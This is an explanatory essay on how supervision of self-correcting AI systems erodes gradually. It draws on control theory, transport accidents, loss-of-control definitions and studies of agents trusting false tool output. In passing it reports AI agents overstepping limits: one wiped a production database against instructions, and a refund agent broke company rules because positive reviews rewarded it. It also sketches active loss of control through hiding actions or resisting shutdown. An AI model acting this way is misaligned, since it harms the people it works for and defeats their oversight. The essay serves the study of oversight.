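# Gradual loss of control when self-correcting systems gain autonomy and lose supervision

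## What gradual loss of control means

Gradual loss of control is a process in which people hand work to an AI system, see good results, check it less, and eventually can't tell when it is wrong or fix its mistakes without unacceptable expense or disruption. The main concern is systems that correct their own mistakes, because people feel safest leaving those unsupervised. All of this can happen with an assistant that handles invoices.

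Suppose a firm has an AI assistant pay its suppliers. The assistant reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's prices, discounts and due dates in a table of agreed terms, works out what the firm owes, and pays. It then checks its totals against the same table and corrects any entries that don't match. In January a bookkeeper approves every payment. The work is good, so by April she checks one in ten, and by October she reads only a monthly summary of how many discrepancies the assistant found and fixed.

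In March the purchasing manager agrees a 5 percent discount with a large supplier by email, and nobody adds it to the table. The supplier keeps billing at list price and leaves customers to deduct the discount. The assistant pays in full. Its totals match the table, and the October summary looks like the February one. The supplier does not report the overpayment, though it would have complained within weeks about an underpayment.

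### The parts and their names

The process has four parts. The *system that acts* enters and pays the invoices. The *correction signal* is the data the system uses to judge whether it has made an error. Here that is the gap between its totals and the table, while in other settings it may be a sensor reading, a test result or the system's own assessment of its work. The *checker* uses that signal to accept or reject the work, and in this firm it is the same assistant on a second pass. The *human reviewer* is the bookkeeper. By October all four depend on the same table. The bookkeeper depends on it because her summary counts only the gaps found by comparing the totals with the table.

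*Autonomy* is how much the system does between one human decision and the next. At the invoice firm, this grows from a single invoice in January to a month of invoices by October. *Supervision* is human review of the system's actions or results, together with the power to stop or change them. In October the bookkeeper still has that power, but she no longer reviews the system's work, so she has no reason to use it. Autonomy and supervision can change separately, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) models them as two simultaneous choices at each step, with an AI agent choosing to act or ask and the human choosing to trust or oversee. Month by month, the invoice firm moves towards the combination in which the agent acts and the human trusts.

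*Self-correction* means that a system finds and fixes its own errors without a human pointing them out. The assistant does this well all year, fixing swapped digits and double entries. A *first-order error* is a mistake in the work itself, such as paying 10,000 dollars when the firm owes 9,500. A *second-order error* is a mistake in judging whether the work contains a mistake, such as approving that payment as correct. Self-correction removes first-order errors only where the system judges the work correctly.

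A checker's *flag rate* is the share of all outputs that it marks as wrong, and its *miss rate* is the share of real errors that it passes as correct. A dashboard shows only the flag rate. If the assistant flags 30 invoices in a batch of 1,000, all of them correctly, the flag rate is 3 percent whether the batch contained 30 wrong invoices or 60, but the miss rate is zero in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

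Measuring a miss rate takes extra human work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 160 bookkeeping tasks, used a language model to grade other models' answers against criteria that accountants had written. To check the grader, three experts judged 1,687 of the same criteria by hand. By majority vote, they found 867 criteria unmet, and the grader had passed 28 of those, a miss rate of 3.2 percent. It had marked 860 as unmet, a flag rate of 51 percent. Anyone running the grader can calculate the flag rate from its output, but the miss rate required three people to judge each item. The grader also had criteria from outside the models under test, which the invoice assistant with its table lacks.

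*Correlated errors* are errors that two systems, or a system and its checker, make on the same cases more often than expected by chance. If the firm buys a second assistant to audit the first and connects it to the same table, both will miss the same overpayments. *Drift* is a slow change in behaviour or standards in which no single step looks like a failure. Over the year, the bookkeeper went from checking every payment to checking one in ten, and then to checking only a summary. An *outside check* is evidence about errors that doesn't pass through the system being checked or share its sources. What counts as outside depends on the error. The bank statement wouldn't reveal the missing discount, because the bank paid what the assistant told it to pay, but the purchasing manager's email would.

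Accounting benchmarks give some idea of how realistic the assistant is. On the 26 APEX-Accounting tasks that involve posting transactions, bills and invoices, the best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met 58.6 percent of the criteria. Across all 160 tasks, no model got more than 2.6 percent fully right on all eight attempts. Benchek and colleagues planted traps and contradictions in the files, so an ordinary month of invoices should go better. Early results can be very good. Penrose Labs, a New York research team, built a test called AccountingBench from a year of one real software company's books. After the first month's close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of a human accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. A firm that judged its assistant on the first month would have had decent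 grounds to relax its supervision.

### Where the definitions draw the line

The leading definition of loss of control comes from the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. It reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". An unclaimed discount doesn't meet this definition, and few people would call it a loss of control. The first edition (2025) required "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the newer wording also covers some cases where people could still regain it. The change matters for slow failures because people can usually recover from them in principle, for example by redoing the accounts.

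The 2025 edition also gives the fullest account of two routes to loss of control. In *passive loss of control*, people hand over decisions to a system and can no longer supervise it, even though it doesn't resist them. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or people may trust them so much that they stop checking, and nobody requires them to check. Competition can push a company to delegate more than it otherwise would. In *active loss of control*, a system undermines human supervision, for instance by hiding what it does or making itself hard to shut down. The bookkeeper is an example of passive loss of control through trust.

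How quickly control is lost is separate from whether the loss is active or passive. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) contrasts a quick, overt takeover with an accumulative loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until something triggers the loss of control. An active loss could be slow if a system undermined its supervisors a little at a time, and a passive loss could be sudden if a government handed over a whole class of decisions in one afternoon. The invoice case is both passive and accumulative.

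Researchers have mostly studied the active route. Bengio and colleagues limit their loss-of-control section to it and mention the passive route in a footnote. They treat unintended behaviour in present-day systems as a question of reliability, and they discuss automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs, under risks to human autonomy. Their section on loss of control therefore covers neither the wrong payment nor the complacent reviewer. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 recent studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence so far. That verdict applies to systems that seek power and resist correction. They grant that control could also fail without power-seeking, but their review left out passive and delegated routes, so its result is not evidence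 for or against gradual loss of control.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the most detailed attempt to grade loss of control by how bad it gets. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their cost. They placed these on two axes, severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used them to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

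*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its upper limit is about 1.4 billion dollars of damage, which Stix and colleagues took from a United States government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The invoice firm's case fits this category and could stay in it for years, since one firm's overpayments will never come near the limit.

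*Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall under it. A slow failure reaches this level when small losses add up. If an error costs 14,000 dollars a year at each of 100,000 firms that use the same assistant, the total is 1.4 billion dollars a year, even though no single firm has seen anything it would call an incident.

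*Strict loss of control* covers maximal, permanent harm, such as human extinction, and includes the other four scenarios. A slow failure leads to this outcome only if the society-wide versions of the argument are correct, in which institutions hand over so many decisions that people cannot take them back. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method.

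The paper distinguishes three degrees but uses "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict cases. It gives a fair reason for this limit. If every misbehaving program counted, officials would receive warnings daily and learn to ignore them.

A definition by outcome has to leave out the early stages of a slow failure. In April the bookkeeper could regain full control in an afternoon by reading the supplier correspondence, so by that definition she has lost nothing. But she has no reason to read it, so the easy remedy doesn't help her. The persistence axis has the same omission. It measures how hard the harm is to stop once somebody tries, and the obstacles that Stix and colleagues list are missing technical knowledge, scarce resources and failures to coordinate. They don't list the possibility that nobody notices the harm. They also used a single cost estimate for both axes, so their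 graph cannot show a harm that is mild each month and very long-lived. They do see the problem in general terms. They call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost, and they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of worse.

Looser definitions include the early stages, along with much else. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this already happens today, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant it so broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting goals and achieving them, and concludes that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence. By that standard, the invoice firm has been losing a little control since March, because it wants to pay what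 it owes and is paying more. This definition describes slow failures better, but it also covers many mere nuisances. It is probably clearest to use "loss of control" for the harmful end state and "drift" for movement towards it, while leaving open whether drift leads to that end state.

### The causal claim

The claim that it does lead there has five steps.

1. The system produces good results, so the people responsible give it more autonomy and review it less.
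2. With less review, the system relies on its own correction to catch mistakes.
3. The data behind that correction contain an error that the system cannot see, because everything it compares them with comes from the same source.
4. The error grows and no signal reports it. The indicators look normal, people take them as grounds for still more autonomy, and the process returns to step 1.
5. By the time some outside fact exposes the error, later work rests on it, few people remember how to do the job by hand, and recovery is costly.

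No step requires a system that deceives anyone or has aims of its own. Cutting review is a human decision, and a sensible one given what the bookkeeper can see. The missing discount is a gap in a table. Stix and colleagues list "pure malfunctions", failures that involve no misaligned goals, as one possible trigger for loss of control, and argue that such malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. *The Oversight Game* likewise describes loss of control as "not necessarily an adversarial event". A deceptive system would make things worse, since it could exploit every one of these openings, but proof that a system is honest would not close them, because an honest assistant with the wrong table still reports wrong totals.

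The claim can fail at any step. Reviewers may keep checking even when the results are good. The correction data may come from several independent sources, so an error in one shows up as a disagreement. Many errors come to light without a review, as when an underpaid supplier complains. The lost discount costs 5 percent of one supplier's bills each month, and that loss grows only if something spreads the error, such as an assistant that fills gaps in the table from its own past payments. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. But a firm that repeats the loop every month gives the chain many chances to hold.

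## How a correction loop fails when its data are wrong

The third step of the causal claim, an error hidden in the system's own correction data, has a simple mathematical form. It applies to any feedback loop, which is a system that repeatedly takes a measurement, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap. A household thermostat is the standard example.

### A thermostat with a bad sensor

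Let *x* be the true temperature of a room, *r* the target and *y* the sensor's reading. The sensor has a bias *b*, so y = x + b. At each step the thermostat changes the temperature by a fraction *k* of the gap between target and reading:

new x = x + k(r − y)

The gain k sets how strongly the thermostat corrects. The temperature stops changing only when the sensor reading y equals the target r. Since y = x + b, where b is the sensor's error, the true temperature x is then r − b. The room approaches this temperature for any k between 0 and 2, because each step multiplies the remaining difference by 1 − k.

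Suppose the target is 20 degrees and the sensor reads 2 degrees too high. The room settles at 18 degrees while the display shows 20, so the displayed error is zero but the true error is 2 degrees. Better correction doesn't help, because the true error doesn't depend on the gain. The gain only affects how quickly the room reaches 18 degrees.

Now let the sensor get worse, with its bias changing by an amount *c* at each step. The reading then follows its own rule:

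new y = y + k(r − y) + c

At each step, the correction moves the reading y towards the target r by k(r − y), and the sensor's drift changes it by c. The two cancel when k(r − y) = −c, so the reading settles at y = r + c/k. If r = 20, k = 0.5 and c = −0.01, the sensor's bias falls by 0.01 degrees at each step and the reading settles at 19.98. After 500 steps the bias has reached −5, so the true temperature is 19.98 + 5 = 24.98 degrees. The reading is only 0.02 degrees below the target, but the room is about 5 degrees above it and still warming.

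The same sensor fault looks very different at other gains:

| Gain k | Display after 500 steps | True temperature after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 15.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.1 | 19.90 | 24.90 |
| 0.5 | 19.98 | 24.98 |
| 1 | 19.99 | 24.99 |

If the thermostat makes no correction and nothing else heats or cools the room, the room stays at the set temperature but the display is wrong, so anyone who walks in can tell that the sensor is broken. Once the thermostat starts correcting, the display reads close to the set temperature while the room is off by nearly the sensor's full error. A stronger correction increases the room's error slightly and reduces the display's. An offset of 0.02 degrees would also be hidden by the normal noise in a cheap sensor's readings.

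A high gain is useful when somebody opens a window, because it makes the thermostat warm the room back up quickly. But a sensor that reads too low produces the same gap between reading and target as a cold room does, so the thermostat responds to both with heat. No processing of the readings alone can recover the bias, because a room at 25 degrees with a sensor that reads five degrees low gives the same readings as a room at 20 degrees with an accurate one. The heating bill would differ, but the thermostat receives only the sensor readings.

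A thermostat's sensor can also stick at one reading. If that reading is the target temperature, the thermostat does nothing, however cold the room gets. If it is below the target, the heater never stops.

The invoice assistant is an example of the basic case, and the missing discount is its bias. It eventually matches the table perfectly but steadily overpays.

### Three transport accidents

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. The receiver kept sending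 positions to the autopilot, marked as invalid, but the autopilot's software didn't act on the marker.

For about 34 hours the autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. The ship was travelling at 14 knots and drifted about half a nautical mile an hour. It ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about 7 million dollars. The error was harder to see than the thermostat's because the wind moved the ship but not the estimate, so the display did not show even the small offset of c/k.

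The bridge had an alarm for bad position data. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position, and on this voyage it would have sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, both positions were calculated from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed until the ship reached the shoal. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots were not an independent check. The receiver had chirped for one second when it lost the satellites, and after that it showed the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. None of the officers noticed these letters before the grounding.

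Several other sources could have exposed the error. Loran-C, a separate navigation system using radio stations on land, gave the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned on the way. The depth alarm was on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The crews of two fishing boats saw a cruise ship where cruise ships didn't go and tried to radio it.

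The officers used the GPS to interpret some of this evidence. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar when and where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably one marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but he told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master mistook this second report of the GPS position for an eyewitness account.

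The Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a bias that was large from the start, unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s, which grew slowly. The plane's flight software included a function called MCAS, which moved the tail surface to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too steep. MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle sensors on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, as Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019.

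Because x = r − b, the reading could return to normal only if the true angle fell about 21 degrees below normal, so the software did not stop. MCAS kept pushing the nose down and the pilots kept bringing it back up, more than 20 times, until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after another false angle reading, killing 157.

The sensor on the other side of Lion Air's plane worked, but MCAS did not use it. The plane also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors. The crew of the previous flight had encountered the same fault, switched off the electric trim that MCAS acted through, and landed safely, but their report left out important details. The flight 610 accident is good evidence that a correction loop will keep acting on false data, but it offers little evidence about failures that nobody notices,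 because the pilots knew within moments that something was wrong.

Adding sensors does not always protect a correction loop from wrong data. An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its flight-control computers compare them and discard a reading that disagrees with the other two. On 27 November 2008, an XL Airways Germany A320 left Perpignan as flight 888T with seven people on board, to check the plane's systems before it went back to its owner at the end of a lease. *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), AINonline's summary of the French investigation, reports that technicians had rinsed the plane without properly protecting the sensors, and that water inside two of them froze at altitude. The accident summary *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008) reports that sensors 1 and 2 stuck in level flight at about 32,000 feet and did not move again.

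The two frozen sensors gave matching readings, so the computers discarded data from the third, the only one still working. The A320 has an automatic protection that limits the angle of attack to keep the wing from stalling. That protection now relied on two readings stuck at an ordinary cruising angle, so it could not detect when the real angle was too high. On the way back, the crew improvised a test of the protection by slowing the plane at low altitude and waiting for it to act. It did not, and the plane stalled and crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

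The BEA's final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), puts most of the blame on the improvised test. According to AINonline, the test left the crew too busy to notice that the sensors had jammed. The technicians were best placed to prevent the fault, since they had not used the protection that would have kept the water out.

A majority vote works well when faults are independent. If each of three sensors independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of freezing on a flight, two or more would freeze on about 3 flights in a million. But one careless rinse can wet all three, and then the chance that two freeze together may be close to the chance that one does. Two AI checkers that agree about a piece of work can likewise both be wrong for the same reason.

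### AI agents and their tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands and other tools and using their output to choose what to do next. The tool output is its reading, and the true state is the actual condition of the files or accounts it works on. An agent doesn't correct by a fixed fraction of the gap, so the formula for drift doesn't apply exactly, but the basic weakness is the same. If the output shows no error, the agent has no reason to correct anything.

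Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, described a small case of this in July 2025. He had asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, to move a project's files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success and tried to move the files into the missing folder one at a time. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before it. Listing the folder's contents after the first command would have revealed the mistake before any file was lost. This is one user's account of one session, but Windows does behave this way, which is easy to check.

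Gupta's agent misread the result of a command, whereas Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what models do when the tool output itself is false. They asked language models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The data were 916 pairs, each containing a function with a known flaw and the same function after its developers fixed it. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four companies.

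Some of the notes were deliberately false. A *false assurance* said that the flawed function had a safety check it actually lacked. A *false alarm* said that the repaired function lacked the check the developers had added. Any model could have refuted either kind by reading the function. In one false assurance, the line cited as a safety check only returned −1. Liu and Gao compared the verdicts with those from the same models given true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes differed.

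With false assurances, the model deepseek-chat found 64 percent of the flawed functions, down from 75 percent with true notes. Liu and Gao tested seven more models to check the result, and four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67 to 79 percent, because the model went to the line in question and found the check that was supposedly missing.

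Deepseek-chat seems to dispute fewer false assurances than false alarms mainly because it rarely checks the assurances. In its ordinary audits, it disputed 80 percent of the false alarms and only 28 percent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 percent of the claims in the false alarms and 76 percent of those in the false assurances. This doesn't explain the whole difference, since the model was still less likely to refute every false claim about a function when the claims were assurances.

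False alarms and false assurances have opposite effects on a correction loop, which matters for gradual loss of control. A false alarm creates an apparent gap between the target and the result, so the agent investigates and may discover the bad data. A false assurance makes the gap appear closed, so the agent moves on. Errors that falsely indicate success are therefore more likely to persist, and they also make the monthly summary look good.

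Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction presented each assurance as a claim still to be verified, and it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent. On a fresh set of functions, the gain shrank to 7 points and was not statistically significant. Printing the source line that contradicted the note didn't help. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate call and then show the auditing model which notes had failed. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54 to 66 percent on 300 new pairs but required twice as many calls. For another model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

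The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and real tools make different mistakes. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, so the result might not carry over to the strongest American ones. Two of the eleven configurations, including qwen-plus, disputed false assurances at least as often as false alarms. On the other hand, the models could easily refute the false notes by reading the function, while the invoice assistant has no such way to check its table.

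Evidence from companies is much thinner. In March 2026, the American business broadcaster CNBC reported two second-hand cases, which the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV relayed. John Bruggeman, security chief of the technology firm CBTS, described one at a drinks manufacturer, and IBM described the other, which involved a customer-service agent. Neither account names the company involved or gives data that would let outsiders check the cause.

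In Bruggeman's story, the manufacturer's AI system didn't recognise new holiday labels, took them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production runs. The company ended up with several hundred thousand surplus cans. If the story is accurate, this is the same failure as the sensor stuck below its target. Making more cans with the same labels could not clear the error signal, so the correction never ended, although a surplus that large is at least hard to overlook.

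The refund agent is the more worrying example. It began approving refunds that broke the company's rules after such decisions had brought in positive reviews. The reviews may all have been genuine, in which case the sensor had no fault in the ordinary sense. It was measuring customer satisfaction when the company wanted correct refunds, and the bias was the difference between the two. A more accurate count of good reviews would only have rewarded the bad refunds more reliably, and a manager watching customer ratings would have seen an improvement.

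### How STPA classifies bad feedback

Safety engineers can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such faults before an accident. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no component breaks. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst identifies how each control action could be unsafe, for example because it comes too late or goes on too long, and finally works out what could cause each unsafe action.

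Feedback is central to the last step. In STPA, a controller acts on its *process model*, its internal picture of the thing it controls, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. The picture can go wrong in several ways, and the cases above cover most of them:

| What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|
| No sensor measures the thing that matters | The refund agent had reviews but no measure of whether refunds followed the rules |
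| A sensor gives a false or frozen value | The angle sensors on Lion Air 610 and XL 888T |
| Correct information exists but the controller doesn't use it | The invalid-data marker on the *Royal Majesty*, and the third sensor on XL 888T |
| The controller misinterprets the feedback it gets | Gemini CLI and the folder that didn't exist |

Feedback can also arrive too late to help. Classifying these faults is useful because each needs a different repair. A better sensor would have saved Lion Air 610, but the *Royal Majesty* already had a correct signal on board and needed an autopilot that used it.

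Two recent studies apply the method to AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts about how AI could make each part of a simple control loop fail. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, and found failure scenarios for the controller, the sensor, the actuator that carries out the controller's decisions, and the process under control. They stress that a system can reach a dangerous state even when every AI in it works exactly as trained. Their study covers only loops with a single controller, not those in which people and AI share control, so it doesn't apply to the invoice firm for most of the year, while the bookkeeper still approves some payments.

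In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic setting, a leading AI company that uses its own coding agent internally. They reconstructed a generic version of such a company from published safety frameworks, regulations and other public documents, and applied STPA and two related methods. One of these, STECA, checks whether a written plan for controlling a system is complete, and it found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Some concerned delay. The monitoring described in the public documents can take 30 minutes to react, by which time an agent that makes one change a minute would have made 30.

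The most relevant gap is that public documents don't specify who writes and maintains the rules that the safeguards enforce, though they do describe controls on what the agent may access and which commands it may run without approval. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the published structure has no feedback on how the rules drift over time. Code reviewers judge each change separately, and nobody has the stated job of measuring the total. In the thermostat example, this would mean approving a step of 0.01 five hundred times in a row. The companies may well have people who do this job without saying so publicly, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also found a named authority that can expand an agent's deployment before an audit, but none that can scale it back.

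## Why a system cannot easily detect errors in its own error-checking

A more capable invoice assistant might not notice the missing discount, however often it compared its totals with the table. Control theory, simple statistics and philosophy each offer a reason why such errors are hard for a system to find itself. The best counterexample comes from computer science, in a class of programs that correct their own answers.

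### One reading for two unknowns

Control theorists call a system *observable* if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea for linear systems. The test for it takes only a few lines for a thermostat with a bad sensor.

The thermostat's state has two parts, the true temperature *x* and the sensor's bias *b*, and its only reading is y = x + b. Suppose that the bias is constant, that the thermostat records how much it heats the room, and that nothing else heats or cools it. The next reading is x + b plus the recorded change. Subtracting that change gives x + b again. The test puts these facts into a grid called the observability matrix, with a row for each reading and a column for each unknown:

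| | Effect of x | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1 | 1 |
| Second reading | 1 | 1 |

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing any that the others imply. Here the second row repeats the first, so the rank is 1, but finding two unknowns requires a rank of 2. Further readings only add copies of the same row, so a year of data can't determine the unknowns any more than one reading can. That is why an overheated room with a faulty sensor and a normal room with an accurate one gave the same readings.

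A second, independent reading makes it possible to find the bias. An accurate thermometer on the wall depends on x alone, so its row is (1, 0) and the rank rises to 2. The bias is then the sensor's reading minus the thermometer's. But if the second instrument gets its value from the first sensor, its row is (1, 1) and the rank stays at 1. A second assistant that uses the same table also leaves the rank unchanged.

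A real wall thermometer also has a bias, *d*, so there are three unknowns and the rank is still 2. The two readings differ by b − d, so a gap means that at least one instrument is wrong but doesn't show which. A third instrument adds one more reading and one more unknown. However many instruments there are, raising the true temperature by one degree and lowering every bias by one degree leaves all the readings unchanged. A majority vote resolves this by assuming that most of the instruments are right, an assumption that was false on flight 888T.

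The argument is weakest where it assumes that nothing else affects the room. Real rooms lose heat, and warmer rooms lose it faster. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, the heater is off, and at each step the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the outdoor temperature. If the room starts at 20 degrees, an accurate sensor reads 20, then 18, then 16.2. If it starts at 25 degrees, a sensor that is 5 degrees too low reads 20, then 17.5, then 15.25. The second set of readings falls faster, which reveals the bias. The second row of the matrix is now (0.9, 1), so the matrix has rank 2 with only one sensor.

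A thermostat whose sensor reads 5 degrees low can detect the error from how the room cools only if it gets the outdoor temperature from another source. If the room cools from 25 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside, the faulty sensor reads 20, 17.5 and 15.25. An accurate sensor would give the same readings in a room that started at 20 degrees when it was −5 degrees outside, and the two would continue to match as the rooms cooled. An outdoor sensor that also read 5 degrees low would show −5 and seem to confirm that the indoor sensor was accurate.

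A system therefore needs some outside fact to detect an error in its own checking, but that fact can come from background knowledge, such as how rooms cool, as well as from a second instrument. This is an advantage for capable AI systems, which have far more background knowledge than a thermostat. If the supplier printed "agreed discount not deducted" in small type on its invoices, an assistant that read the whole page could ask about the discount, while one that read only the amounts could not. Greater ability helps a system detect an error only if the error changes the data the system receives.

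### What the flag rate leaves open

Counting errors leads to a similar problem. Let *e* be the error rate, the share of outputs that contain an error, and let *m* be the checker's miss rate. If the checker never raises a false alarm, then:

flag rate = e(1 − m)

The share of outputs that contain an error and still get through is e × m. A dashboard that displays only the flag rate therefore gives one equation for two unknowns. Suppose a system has produced 10,000 outputs and flagged 200 of them, a flag rate of 2 percent. Any of these rows could be true:

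| Miss rate | Errors made | Errors flagged | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 10% | 222 | 200 | 22 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 98% | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

The dashboard is the same in all five cases, although the error rates differ. If the checker misses 10 percent of errors, about 2.2 percent of outputs are wrong and 0.22 percent are released with undetected errors. If it misses 90 percent, 20 percent of outputs are wrong and 18 percent are released with undetected errors, about 80 times as many. In the last row, every output is wrong.

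Collecting more of the same data gives a more precise value for the flag rate, e(1 − m), but doesn't separate the error rate e from the miss rate m. Chance can easily move the flag rate by 0.3 percentage points in either direction after 10,000 outputs, but by only 0.03 after a million.

If there are no false alarms, a 2 percent flag rate means that at least 2 percent of the outputs contain errors. If there may be false alarms, the flag rate no longer sets a minimum, because a checker that wrongly flags 2 percent of correct outputs would produce the same rate even if every output were correct. A person can restore the minimum by reviewing the flagged outputs and discarding the false alarms. But this person won't find the errors the checker missed, because those are all in outputs that it passed and the person doesn't review.

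Trends in the flag rate are just as ambiguous, and people often rely on them when deciding how much to supervise. Suppose the flag rate falls from 3 percent in spring to 1 percent in autumn. In spring, the system made errors in 4 percent of its outputs and missed 25 percent of those errors, so 1 percent of its outputs went out wrong. If it now makes a third as many errors and still misses 25 percent of them, that share has fallen to 0.33 percent. If it makes just as many errors but misses 75 percent of them, the share has tripled to 3 percent. The manager sees the same decline in flags in both cases, and it looks like a reason to cut the review.

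A system can find out whether its first check was poor by checking its work again, provided that each miss is a matter of chance. A checker with a 90 percent miss rate that let 1,800 errors through would flag about 180 of them on a second pass. One with a 10 percent miss rate that let 22 through would flag about 20, so the system could tell from its logs which kind of checker it had. But if a checker misses the same errors every time, perhaps because it lacks the relevant fact, its second pass will find none of them. New flags on a second pass are therefore good evidence that the first pass was poor, but a second pass with no new flags could mean either that no errors remain or that the checker can't detect them.

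Nobody can tell from the system's own logs, however extensive, whether its error rate is 2.2 percent or 20 percent unless they already have reason to think the checker misses errors at random. Without that reason, they need evidence from outside the system about the errors that the checker passed.

### The driver who tests her gauge by reading it

A long, clean record seems like evidence of reliability, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether it can be. Thomas Reid, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher, thought that using reason to prove reason reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he was honest, since he would say yes either way.

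The best-known modern example is Jonathan Vogel's, published in 2000, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains it step by step. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge, but she has no information about how reliable it is. She believes whatever it shows. One day she sees that it reads full, so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she concludes that the gauge was right. She does this on many days, with different readings, and concludes from the perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

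Roxanne has never looked in the tank. Vogel used her to attack reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her eyesight and the gauge are reliable, and generalising from many cases usually is too, so the theory seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, though most people think it isn't.

In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Stewart Cohen (2010) imagines testing his own colour vision. Someone across the room holds up a card. It looks red to him, so he believes that it is red. He combines these two beliefs, that the card looks red and that it is red, and infers that his colour vision worked. After enough cards, he notes that he has made no errors and concludes that his colour vision is reliable. The mistake is surprisingly hard to find, because trusting one's eyes is normal, joining two beliefs is harmless, and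 people generalise from samples all the time. Yet if red things always looked green to him, the test would not reveal it.

Vogel proposed a rule that would block the last step, the inference from a perfect record to general reliability. Cohen argues that the mistake comes earlier. A person can't learn that their colour vision worked on even one card just by looking at the card, so the perfect record doesn't show that it worked on any of them. On this view, a larger sample wouldn't help Roxanne, because a thousand readings have the same defect as one.

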